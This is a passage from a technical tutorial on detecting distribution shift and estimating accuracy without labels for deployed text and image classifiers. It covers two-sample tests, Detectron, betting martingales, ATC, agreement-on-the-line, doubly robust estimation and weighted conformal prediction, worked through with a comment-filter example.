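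One can run a KS test on each number in a representation h(x). Running many tests produces more false alarms, so the usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. A DistilBERT representation has 768 numbers, so at least one test must have a p-value below 0.000065 to indicate a shift.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors at once. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. The usual choice is

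k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a common rule derives it from the median distance between points in the pooled samples. The statistic is

MMD² = (average k within the reference sample) + (average k within the recent sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

If the average similarity is 0.40 within each sample and 0.37 between them, MMD² is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.06. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the statistic is close to zero. A permutation test sets the threshold for detecting a shift. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions of h(x) are identical, so the test will detect any difference between them given a large enough sample. Computing time grows with the square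 of the sample size because the statistic uses the similarity of every pair.

### The domain classifier

A third approach is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell source inputs from target inputs, using half of each sample for training and the other half to measure accuracy. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy should be close to 50% when the samples are the same size. With 1,000 held-out inputs, accuracy above about 53% is significant at the 5% level.

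Its output also gives an estimate of the density ratio. Let c(x) be the probability that the domain classifier gives to "target", after training on nₛ source and nₜ target inputs. If the probabilities are accurate, Bayes' rule gives

c(x) = nₜ pₜ(x) / (nₛ pₛ(x) + nₜ pₜ(x))

Dividing this by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator, and rearranging gives

w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x) = (nₛ/nₜ) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

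If there are as many source inputs as target inputs and c(x) = 0.9, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The same output would give a ratio of 90 if there were ten times as many source inputs as target inputs.

When the domain classifier is very confident, a small change in its output causes a large change in the weight. With equal samples, an output of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and an output of 0.995 gives 199. If the classifier separates the samples perfectly, every source input gets a weight near zero, so the weights are not useful. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this happened for three out of four safety classifiers, and that first reducing the representations to 32 dimensions helped.

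### How the representation limits the test

A test can detect only changes that its representation preserves. In the earlier example of a model that drops emoji, a test on the model's representations would miss the rise in eye-roll emoji. A test on scores can miss a rise in coded insults if the filter gives them the same low scores as harmless comments. The platform most needs an alarm in this case, because the filter is failing to catch the insults.

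Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared representations on two small-image benchmarks, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the objects of CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated, shifted and enlarged images, made adversarial changes, and removed images of one class. The table gives the share of these simulated shifts that each test detected at the 5% level, by the number of target images:

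| Representation | Test | 20 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | KS | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier's predicted labels | Chi-squared | 7% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier's output | Binomial | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 27% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 15% | 28% | 55% | not run |

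The classifier's own probabilities worked best overall, and a platform already has them. Reducing them to a predicted label loses much of the information. The autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a short vector, had random weights. The domain classifier needs many images because it must learn the difference between original and new inputs from half of them.

The detection rates behind these averages varied widely between shifts. With 10,000 images, the KS test on probabilities always detected strong noise but detected the weakest noise in only 10% of cases, barely above the false-alarm rate. With 100 images, tests of this kind detected 25% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images and 64% of those that affected all of them.

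Rabanser and colleagues left text for future work. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) applied KS and MMD to three text representations: weighted word counts (TF-IDF), doc2vec and BERT. BERT worked best. Both tests detected every level of drift, but with word counts their p-values were too low even when there was no drift, averaging 0.00 for MMD and 0.05 for KS. A correct test should average about 0.5 without drift, so the detections at higher levels of drift with word counts are not evidence of a good test.

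*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) describes a newer test that pools the reference and recent texts, then counts how many of the reference texts' nearest neighbours are also reference texts. With 250 texts in each sample and one neighbour per text, the expected count is about 125 if nothing has changed. A much higher count means that the recent texts are distributed differently from the reference texts.

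Counting only from the reference side helps when the recent sample is more spread out. In high dimensions, the nearest neighbour of every point is then a reference point, so the new test counts 250, compared with the 125 expected without a shift. An older, symmetric test also counts recent texts whose nearest neighbour is recent. There are none in this case, so its total is also 250, almost exactly the 249.5 expected without a shift. In simulations of this case, the new test was the most powerful and the symmetric one had almost no power. MMD did better when only the mean moved.

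Zakharov and colleagues simulated only recent samples that were at least as spread out as the reference. If the recent sample were much less spread out, every reference point's nearest neighbour would be a recent point. The count would fall to zero, and a test that raises an alarm only at high counts would miss the change. This could matter if many users start polishing their posts with the same language model.

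On real text, most tests could tell abstracts written by people from abstracts written by GPT-4 at moderate sample sizes. But when the threshold came from a formula, the false-alarm rate strayed from the intended 5%. Setting the threshold by shuffling the human and GPT-4 labels fixed this with little loss of power, so the permutation test is the safer choice for text representations.

### Detecting single inputs

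A two-sample test evaluates a whole batch, but a platform may want to know which inputs are unusual. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls these two tasks window-level and sample-level detection. Sample-level detection scores each input by how unusual it is and flags those above a cutoff.

The choice of score again determines which changes one can detect. For the ageing hospital notes, laws and preprint abstracts described earlier, Liu and colleagues used three scores to flag texts on which the classifier was uncertain, texts whose representations lay far from the source average, and texts with many technical terms that were rare in the source. The last two can flag a text even when the classifier is confident. But Liu and colleagues flagged the top 10% of texts on each of those two, so they would have flagged some texts even if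 nothing had changed. This is a reasonable way to choose texts for retraining, but it can't show whether a shift has occurred.

Heng and Soh detected covariate shift in individual images. They used CLIP, without training it for the task, to identify images from the six shifted datasets in their benchmark, ImageNet-CS, and it outperformed traditional supervised detectors. CLIP is therefore useful for detecting changes in image style or quality, but a classifier may still label a detected image correctly. CLIP itself labels 74.0% of ImageNet-R's renditions correctly, so a system that rejected every rendition would discard about three right answers for each wrong one.

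*Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) proposes that a detector should accept shifted images that the classifier in use labels correctly and reject those it doesn't. This target is closer to what a platform needs, but it makes detection as hard as predicting the classifier's errors.

Covariate shift also makes new classes harder to detect. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP-based methods for spotting images of unknown classes had an AUROC more than 20% lower on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C than on ImageNet. Such a detector may become unreliable at the same time as a platform's classifier becomes less accurate.

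### Monitoring a stream

A platform that tests repeatedly for a change in inputs will eventually get a false alarm. If it runs an independent test at the 5% level every day and the inputs never change, the probability of at least one alarm is 79% after 30 days and 99% after 100. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, but the platform must know in advance how many tests it will run, and each test becomes less sensitive.

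One can also set the threshold by simulation. Leong's KS monitor compares a sliding window of recent scores with a fixed reference. One runs it on 50 simulated streams without a shift, records the largest statistic in each, and uses the 97th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. This threshold is valid only for streams as long and as varied as the simulated ones. On mixed real traffic, the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high until Leong recalibrated the monitor.

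Betting tests limit the probability of a false alarm over any length of time. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains and extends a version built on conformal p-values. The test scores how unusual each new input is, for example by its distance to its nearest neighbours. The input's p-value is the share of inputs, among the reference inputs and the new one, that are more unusual, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After a shift, small p-values usually become more common.

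Now imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the next p-value will be small. After each p-value, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 − (p − 0.5)

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so wealth is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Ville's inequality states that the probability that a non-negative martingale ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. A platform that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100 times its starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. If a shift made every p-value 0.1, wealth would pass that threshold after 14 inputs, since 1.4¹⁴ is about 111. In practice, the gambler also bets some money on large p-values and holds some back, because the direction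 of the change is unknown.

This martingale raises an alarm for any lasting change in the inputs, including harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues run a second martingale beside it that uses labels as they arrive. Its p-values measure how badly the model predicted each label, and it weights the reference examples by a density ratio that a domain classifier estimates during monitoring. It should raise an alarm only if the labelling rule has changed or the estimated density ratio is wrong. The two together suggest a diagnosis:

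| Input-only martingale | Weighted martingale with labels | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift that weighting can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The middle row is less certain than the others. If a platform gets new kinds of comments and changes its guidelines in the same month, both martingales may raise an alarm, and a reader using the table would wrongly conclude that only the inputs had changed.

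Prinster and colleagues tested the weighted martingale on CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness. When more than half of the images were clean and the rest slightly altered, an unweighted martingale with labels raised an alarm but the weighted one did not. The weighted one raised an alarm when 70% of the images had the most severe alteration. On three tables of numerical data where the labelling rule changed, it detected the change after an average of 116 to 190 observations. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, a method that tracked how often the model's prediction intervals missed the true value needed 537 to 803. These results depend on getting a label soon after each prediction, which few text platforms do.

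### Harmless and harmful changes

Without labels, an alarm shows only that the inputs have probably changed. If the share of plain comments in the earlier comment filter example rises from 90% to 99%, a test with enough data will raise an alarm, even though the filter's accuracy rises from 91.5% to 94.7%.

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in real images too. They trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of a circle around each one, and tested it on photographs from the other half. The shift tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a harmless difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, where the sixes slant differently.

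Label shift can cause the same alarm as covariate shift, as in the earlier example of the filter that flags slurs. Rabanser and colleagues simulated label shift by removing images of one class. With 10,000 images, the KS test on the classifier's probabilities detected the shift in 70% of cases. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which repeats these experiments, explains that the tests detect the missing class through its effect on the inputs. Leong's benchmark is similarly ambiguous because most of its shifted prompts are harmful and its reference prompts are benign.

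A few labels can show whether a detected shift has hurt accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier is most certain come from the target, then checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. These inputs help to show what has changed, but accuracy on them is a poor estimate of overall accuracy. If half of the comments become coded, for example, the domain classifier will be most certain about the coded ones. The filter is 60% accurate on those but 77.5% accurate on the whole stream. A random sample of target comments would give the right figure on average.

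### Detectron

Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduced, tries to detect only changes that could harm a given classifier f, and it needs no target labels. Its premise is that f is unreliable on new inputs if another classifier can do equally well on the source and still disagree with f on them. The method has four steps:

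1. Starting from f, train a new classifier g to predict the source labels correctly and to disagree with f on the new inputs. With two labels, disagreeing means predicting the other one. With more, the loss rewards g for spreading its probability evenly over all labels except f's.
2. Give each disagreement a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new inputs. With 50 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them is worth 50/51, less than getting one more source example right. This keeps g accurate on the source.
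3. Remove the inputs on which g disagrees with f and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in all. The disagreement rate is the share of new inputs on which at least one of them disagrees with f.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with held-out source inputs in place of the new ones. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new inputs is higher than in 95% of these runs.

The fourth step matters because a flexible model can learn to disagree on almost any small set of inputs. The comparison shows whether disagreement is easier to learn on the new inputs than on ordinary source inputs. A variant replaces the disagreement rate with the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions, which measures how evenly those predictions are spread across the classes.

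Ginsberg and colleagues compared this variant with other tests on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for CIFAR-10, and on Camelyon17, which consists of tissue images from several hospitals. Accuracy fell substantially on both. The table gives the share of 100 random samples in which each test detected the shift, with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
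|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on classifier's probabilities | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Domain classifier | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron (entropy) | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% |

Detectron is much more powerful than the alternatives when a platform has only a few dozen inputs, but it takes more compute because every test requires training several models. Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on images and medical tables, so its power on text is unknown. In *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) try to reduce the compute needed for training by using a generative model to produce the classifiers' weights directly.

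An alarm from Detectron does not prove that accuracy fell. In the example by Johansson and colleagues, either of two features gives the right label for every source input, but only the second does so in the target. If f uses the second feature, it gets every target input right, yet Detectron can train a g that uses the first, matches f on the source and disagrees with it on every target input. Detectron would raise the same alarm if f used the first feature and got every target input wrong. The alarm shows that the source data do not determine the labels of the new inputs, which is a good reason to collect labels for them.

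Detectron can also miss a harmful shift if the model class is too simple, as Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier interval example, the best single cut on the source classifies only 52.5% of target inputs correctly. Any other single cut that disagrees with it on many target inputs would get about half of the source wrong, so Detectron would find little disagreement and miss the shift.

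## Can accuracy and uncertainty be estimated without new labels?

A platform that detects a change in its inputs also needs to know how many errors its classifier now makes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. It also proved that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine the target accuracy of every classifier if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible labelling rule. Estimating the accuracy of any classifier is as hard as finding the best one for the target, because one could compare the estimates for classifiers that follow different rules and keep the best.

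Under covariate shift with overlap, the source labeling rule is the only one possible on the target, so target accuracy could be computed from the density ratio. Because this ratio is hard to estimate for text and images, most methods rely on some other assumption instead.

### Importance-weighted validation

Developers often estimate risk by cross-validation. They split the labelled data into parts, train on all but one, measure the loss on the part left out, and average the results over the parts. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by the density ratio. If the developer leaves out one example at a time, the estimate is

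R̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(fᵢ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where fᵢ is the classifier trained without example i. On average, this equals the target risk of a classifier trained on n − 1 examples. The proof applies the weighted-risk identity from the first section to each held-out example. It works for any loss, model and training method, but it assumes that the density ratio is finite and known.

One experiment tested importance-weighted cross-validation by fitting a straight line to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how strongly the density ratio weighted the training examples. Choosing this setting by ordinary cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.356, compared with 0.077 for importance-weighted cross-validation and 0.069 for the best possible setting. Estimating the density ratio from data made the results only slightly worse.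 But this problem has only one input variable, whereas a text representation has hundreds.

Choosing between models without target labels remains difficult. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) cites an earlier evaluation in which none of the existing validation criteria correlated strongly with target performance. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) compares methods for adapting a model to an unlabelled target. Eleven methods ranked above the unadapted model when target labels guided the choice of settings, but only nine did when the choice relied on a criterion that a developer could use in practice.

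### Average confidence and a learned threshold

The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the classifier's average confidence on target inputs, where confidence is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. This estimate is correct if the classifier is calibrated on the target, meaning, for example, that it is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 80%. Networks calibrated on the source are often poorly calibrated on new inputs. The AI-text detector that Shen and colleagues tested on new topics had an average confidence above 94% but an accuracy of about 69%.

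Another method, difference of confidences, estimates target accuracy by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. It assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same in the source and the target.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, has three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out source data.
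2. Find the confidence threshold that this share of the source inputs exceeds.
3. Use the share of target inputs above the same threshold as the estimate of target accuracy.

Suppose a comment filter gets 8 of 10 held-out source comments right, and its confidences are as follows:

| Comments | Confidences, in order | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.55 | 83.6% |
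| Target | 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78, 0.72, 0.68, 0.62, 0.58, 0.53 | 75.9% |

Eight of the ten source comments have confidence above 0.70, which matches the source accuracy of 80%, so ATC uses 0.70 as its threshold. Six of the ten target comments are above it, so ATC estimates a target accuracy of 60%. Average confidence gives 75.9%, and difference of confidences gives 80 − 7.7 = 72.3%. We can't tell from the unlabelled data which of the three estimates is closest to the true accuracy.

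ATC assumes only that the share of comments above the threshold still equals the accuracy in the target. Individual comments above the threshold can be misclassified. In a simple model where one feature determines the label and a second tends to accompany it, ATC remains correct when the only change is in the strength of the second feature's association with the label. It overestimates accuracy if the values of the first feature shrink to a narrower range. It would also overestimate accuracy if users adopted coded insults that a filter confidently labels harmless.

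The table gives the average absolute error of each estimate, in percentage points. All three estimates use temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen to improve calibration on the source data.

| Target | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
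| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| LIVING-17, subtypes absent from training | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

ATC is the most accurate of the three methods in every row, but it isn't always accurate enough to be useful. DistilBERT lost only 2.8 points on new Amazon reviewers in the WILDS tests, so ATC's error of 1.6 points is more than half the loss. On LIVING-17, where the target data include kinds of living things missing from the training data, ATC's estimate is off by 14.5 points.

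### Agreement between models

One can also estimate accuracy from how often classifiers from two training runs disagree. If they disagree on 12% of target inputs, the estimated error rate is 12%. This estimate also needs calibration on the target, and it was off by 17.9 points on the Amazon reviews.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more reliable pattern in hundreds of neural networks and more than 20 benchmarks. For each pair of networks, they measured how often the two gave the same label on the source and on the target. For many shifts, these agreement rates fell close to a straight line, and the networks' accuracies fell on nearly the same line:

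Φ⁻¹(accₜ) = a × Φ⁻¹(accₛ) + b

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Because agreement needs no labels, a developer can fit a and b to the agreement rates and apply the line to a network's source accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, fitting the agreement rates gave a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network with 95% source accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, so the estimated target accuracy is 88.6%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

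A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each network's agreement with the others on the target, and needs at least three networks. Its average error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2, compared with 1.2 and 1.1 for ATC. On Camelyon17, where neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line, ALine-D was wrong by 5.5 points and ATC by 11.9. A developer can check whether agreement follows a line before trusting the estimate, which is an advantage over confidence-based methods. The networks can be saved versions from a single training run, though errors were then somewhat larger.

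The method assumes that agreement and accuracy follow the same line, which has been observed in experiments but not proved. This did not hold for other kinds of model, such as random forests. It would also fail if all the networks learned the same shortcut. In Johansson and colleagues' two-feature example, classifiers that rely on the wrong feature agree on every target input and get every one wrong.

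### Tests on language and vision-language models

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found the same pattern in language models fine-tuned for question answering, even when they came from different base models. In its image tests, ALine-D's average error was 2.0% of the true value on CIFAR-10.1 and 15.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 2.6% and 15.9% for ATC. The ImageNet-C errors were this large even after excluding corruptions with weakly correlated agreement, so checking for a linear relationship does not guarantee a close estimate.

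Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tested ATC on nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten sets of science and mathematics questions. They fitted the threshold on up to four sets and estimated accuracy on the others. ATC needs a single score for each answer, but a language model's answer has many tokens, so they tried 17 ways to compute one. The median error ranged from 8 to 20 points depending on the score. The best score was the highest entropy of the next-token probabilities at any point in the answer. Perplexity, a common measure based on the average probability of the tokens, gave an error of 17 points.

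Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also trained a small classifier on several of these scores to predict whether an answer was correct. It did worse than the best versions of ATC, with a median error of 13 points. Its estimates for a whole set could be accurate even when it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, because errors on individual answers cancelled out. The choice of labelled questions mattered more than the design of the classifier. The median error was 20 to 27 points with one labelled set, depending on the language model, and 6 to 16 with four.

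Agreement can also replace labels in calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement to set the confidence of language models, and tests this method on languages absent from the calibration data. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' token probabilities.

Users can also set a confidence threshold for accepting answers without human review. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) trained a model to score answers, then applied it to six question-answering datasets that were not in its training data. At the same threshold of 0.5, 88% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 95% on familiar datasets, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong more than doubled. The scores still ranked answers better than token probabilities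 did.

Results for images are similarly mixed. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared the methods on altered heart images from the two rarest classes. Average confidence was wrong by 15.1 points, difference of confidences by 14.4 and ATC by 3.2. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) detects CLIP's individual errors by comparing images with ImageNet's training set, and identifies ImageNet-A as a case that shows the limits of this approach. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing estimates become unreliable because they use only the evaluated model's outputs, and adds a second, more general model as a guide. This could help when the classifier is confidently wrong, if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes.

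### The doubly robust estimator

Weighting source losses and predicting target losses are two ways to estimate the target risk. The doubly robust estimator combines them. It uses a model g(x), fitted to labelled source data, that predicts the classifier's loss on input x:

R̂ₜ = source average of w(x) × (L(f(x), y) − g(x)) + target average of g(x)

The estimate averages the loss that g predicts on every target input, then corrects that average using g's errors on the source data, weighted by w. It is right on average if either w or g is right. If g is right, its errors average zero under any weights. If w is right, the weighted source average of g cancels the target average of g, leaving only the weighted source loss.

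In the earlier comment filter example, the error rate is 5% on plain comments and 40% on coded ones, and the target risk is 22.5%. If g wrongly predicts a 10% error rate for both kinds, the correct weights of 0.556 and 5 give a correction of 0.9 × 0.556 × (0.05 − 0.10) + 0.1 × 5 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.125. Adding the predicted 0.10 gives 0.225, the target risk. If the platform also sets every weight to 1, the correction is −0.015 and the estimate is 8.5%, which is the source risk.

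Under covariate shift, the bias is the error in w times the error in g, averaged over the source distribution. Moderate errors in both can therefore produce a small bias, but only if they do not tend to occur on the same inputs.

### Variables that the representation omits

In practice both w and g depend on a representation h(x), which may omit relevant information. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of omitted variable. Some lie outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, and others are in the text but not in its representation. They assume that covariate shift and overlap hold given the full text and the outside variables. Given h(x) alone, the probability of a label may still change, as it did for the model that drops emoji.

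Their bound on the resulting bias of the doubly robust estimate extends earlier work on causal inference by Chernozhukov and others:

|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

In the emoji example, the share of "Great work" comments that are insults rises from 10% to 50%. Suppose the classifier labels all of these comments as praise. They share one representation, so g predicts an error rate of 10% and every weight is 1. The doubly robust estimate is therefore 10%, but the true error rate on the target is 50%.

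| Term | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error (root mean square) of g when it predicts the loss from h(x) | 0.3 |
| ν | Typical size (root mean square) of the weights computed from h(x) | 1 |
| C_Y | Square root of the share of g's squared error that the omitted variables would remove | 1 |
| C_D | Square root of the proportional increase in the mean squared weight if the weights also used the omitted variables | 1.33 |
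| ρ | Correlation between the changes that the omitted variables would make to g and to the weights | 1 |

The product is 0.4, which equals the difference between 50% and 10%. The bound is zero if the omitted variable affects only the loss or only the shift, because then C_D or C_Y is zero.

A developer can calculate σ and ν from the data, but not the other three quantities in the bound. Lin and colleagues suggest benchmarking those, for example by removing some features from h(x) and measuring how much w and g change. Adding the bound to the doubly robust estimate gives a worst-case risk for the assumed strength of the omitted variables.

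They tested this on competition mathematics problems, with MATH as the source and MATH-Perturb as the target. MATH-Perturb has one version with superficial changes to the MATH problems and a harder version with changes to their logic. They evaluated GPT-4.1, which had probably seen the original problems in training. They estimated w and g with word lists, older language models such as BERT, and GPT-4.1 itself. The standard doubly robust estimate overestimated performance on both versions, and more so on the harder one.

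Lin and colleagues' worst-case estimate matched the true performance once they assumed strong enough omitted variables, so the bound can cover the gap, but they needed the target labels to find that strength. Most of the weaker models estimated almost complete overlap between MATH and the harder version, with a ν² of about 1.2, so they missed the change in logic. GPT-4.1 picked up a much larger difference, and its estimates needed the smallest allowance for omitted variables. One plausible omitted variable is whether GPT-4.1 had already seen a problem, which the problem's wording may not reveal.

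Lin and colleagues also trained models to minimise the worst-case risk instead of the doubly robust estimate. They first used Amazon reviews with artificial labels, which let them control what information the model lacked. The advantage of worst-case training grew as the omitted variables became stronger.

Lin and colleagues then used two real datasets. In the hate speech dataset, the source comments came from Reddit and the target comments from Gab, another social network. In EmoBank, annotators had rated how positive sentences sounded. The writers of the source sentences had intended a positive tone, and the writers of the target sentences a negative one. For each dataset, the researchers tried 11 values of the product ρ × C_Y × C_D, starting from zero, which is ordinary doubly robust training. Performance on the target rose and then fell as the assumed bias grew. The gain peaked at about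 0.8 for EmoBank and 0.06 for hate speech.

The difference between the peaks is plausible, because a writer's intention cannot be fully determined from a sentence, whereas the Reddit comments came from communities chosen to resemble Gab's users. But finding the peak requires target labels. A developer without them has to rely on the benchmark, and too pessimistic a value can make the classifier worse. The models were also simple linear models with features derived from word lists, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

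### Conformal prediction

The methods above estimate the accuracy of a whole batch. Conformal prediction expresses the uncertainty of each prediction by returning a set of labels, such as {hateful, harmless}, that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. In the common "split" version, a developer takes n labelled examples held out from training and scores each one, for example as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For 90% coverage, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

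The guarantee holds because, if the new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. It holds for any classifier, though an inaccurate one will produce large sets. Covariate shift breaks the guarantee because the ranks are no longer equally likely. For example, if sets contain the right label for 95% of plain comments and 45% of coded ones, coverage is 90% when a tenth of comments are coded and 70% when half are.

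Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting the scores. Calibration example i counts for

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The new input's own share, with w(x) on top, goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares add up to the desired coverage.

Suppose a platform wants 80% coverage and has nine calibration comments. Eight are plain, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40, and one is coded, with a score of 0.70. Without weights, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.40. If each plain comment has a weight of 0.556 and each coded one a weight of 5, the weights of the nine comments and a new plain comment add up to 10. The eight plain calibration comments make up 44% of that total and the coded one 50%, so the cumulative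 share first passes 80% at a score of 0.70, which becomes the threshold. If the filter gives the new comment a 35% probability of being hateful, the unweighted prediction set is {harmless} and the weighted set is {hateful, harmless}.

For a new coded comment, the weights add up to 14.4, and the nine calibration comments make up only 65% of that total. The threshold is then infinite, and the set contains every label because one coded example is too little evidence to rule any out.

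Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, predicting numerical intervals instead of sets of labels. With a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% under an artificial shift. Weighting by the true density ratios raised it to 90.8%, and weighting by ratios estimated with a domain classifier raised it to 91.0%. Coverage varied more between runs with weighting, because weighting reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the comment filter example, 1,000 calibration comments would have an effective sample size of only 360.

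This was an easy case, with five input variables and a shift that logistic regression could describe exactly. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) states that correct coverage requires the density ratio to be known exactly or approximated well. If the estimated weights are all equal, the method is the same as the unweighted one and does not restore the lost coverage. Something close to this happened when Leong estimated the weights for safety classifiers. If the weight for a new input is too large, its prediction set contains every label. The random forest that Tibshirani and colleagues used as a domain classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, and therefore an infinite weight, so they limited its outputs to between 0.01 and 0.99. Weighting by the density ratio corrects only covariate shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits a separate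 version for label shift to Podkopaev and Ramdas.

A threshold can depend heavily on the data used to set it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses a related method to decide which questions a model may answer while controlling its error rate. With a threshold set on one group of multiple-choice questions, two of the models answered none from another group. When the shift was between two sets of open-ended questions, the models answered none even with density-ratio weights or labelled target examples.

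*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala, 2026) tested text classifiers on African languages. A single threshold with a 90% target covered only 77.5% and 81.2% of tweets in two languages absent from training, and only 77.5% of news in Somali, which was in the training data. Density ratios are unlikely to help with a new language, because its texts barely overlap with the source data. With one or two hundred labels per language, separate thresholds brought coverage to between 89.1% and 91.0%. Meeting the 90% target also required more human review, with 43% of Somali news and more than 80% of Amharic tweets referred to a person.

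## Does reweighting the training data help?

The density ratio can correct a classifier's training as well as an estimate of its accuracy. Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss on the source examples. Importance-weighted training multiplies each example's loss by its weight first, so it minimises

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

For any fixed classifier f, this average is an unbiased estimate of the target risk, by the weighted-risk identity. In the comment filter example, the weights are 5 and 0.556, so an error on a coded comment counts nine times as much as an error on a plain one.

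A developer can get the weights from a domain classifier or from a method that estimates the ratio directly. The best-known direct methods are kernel mean matching and KLIEP.

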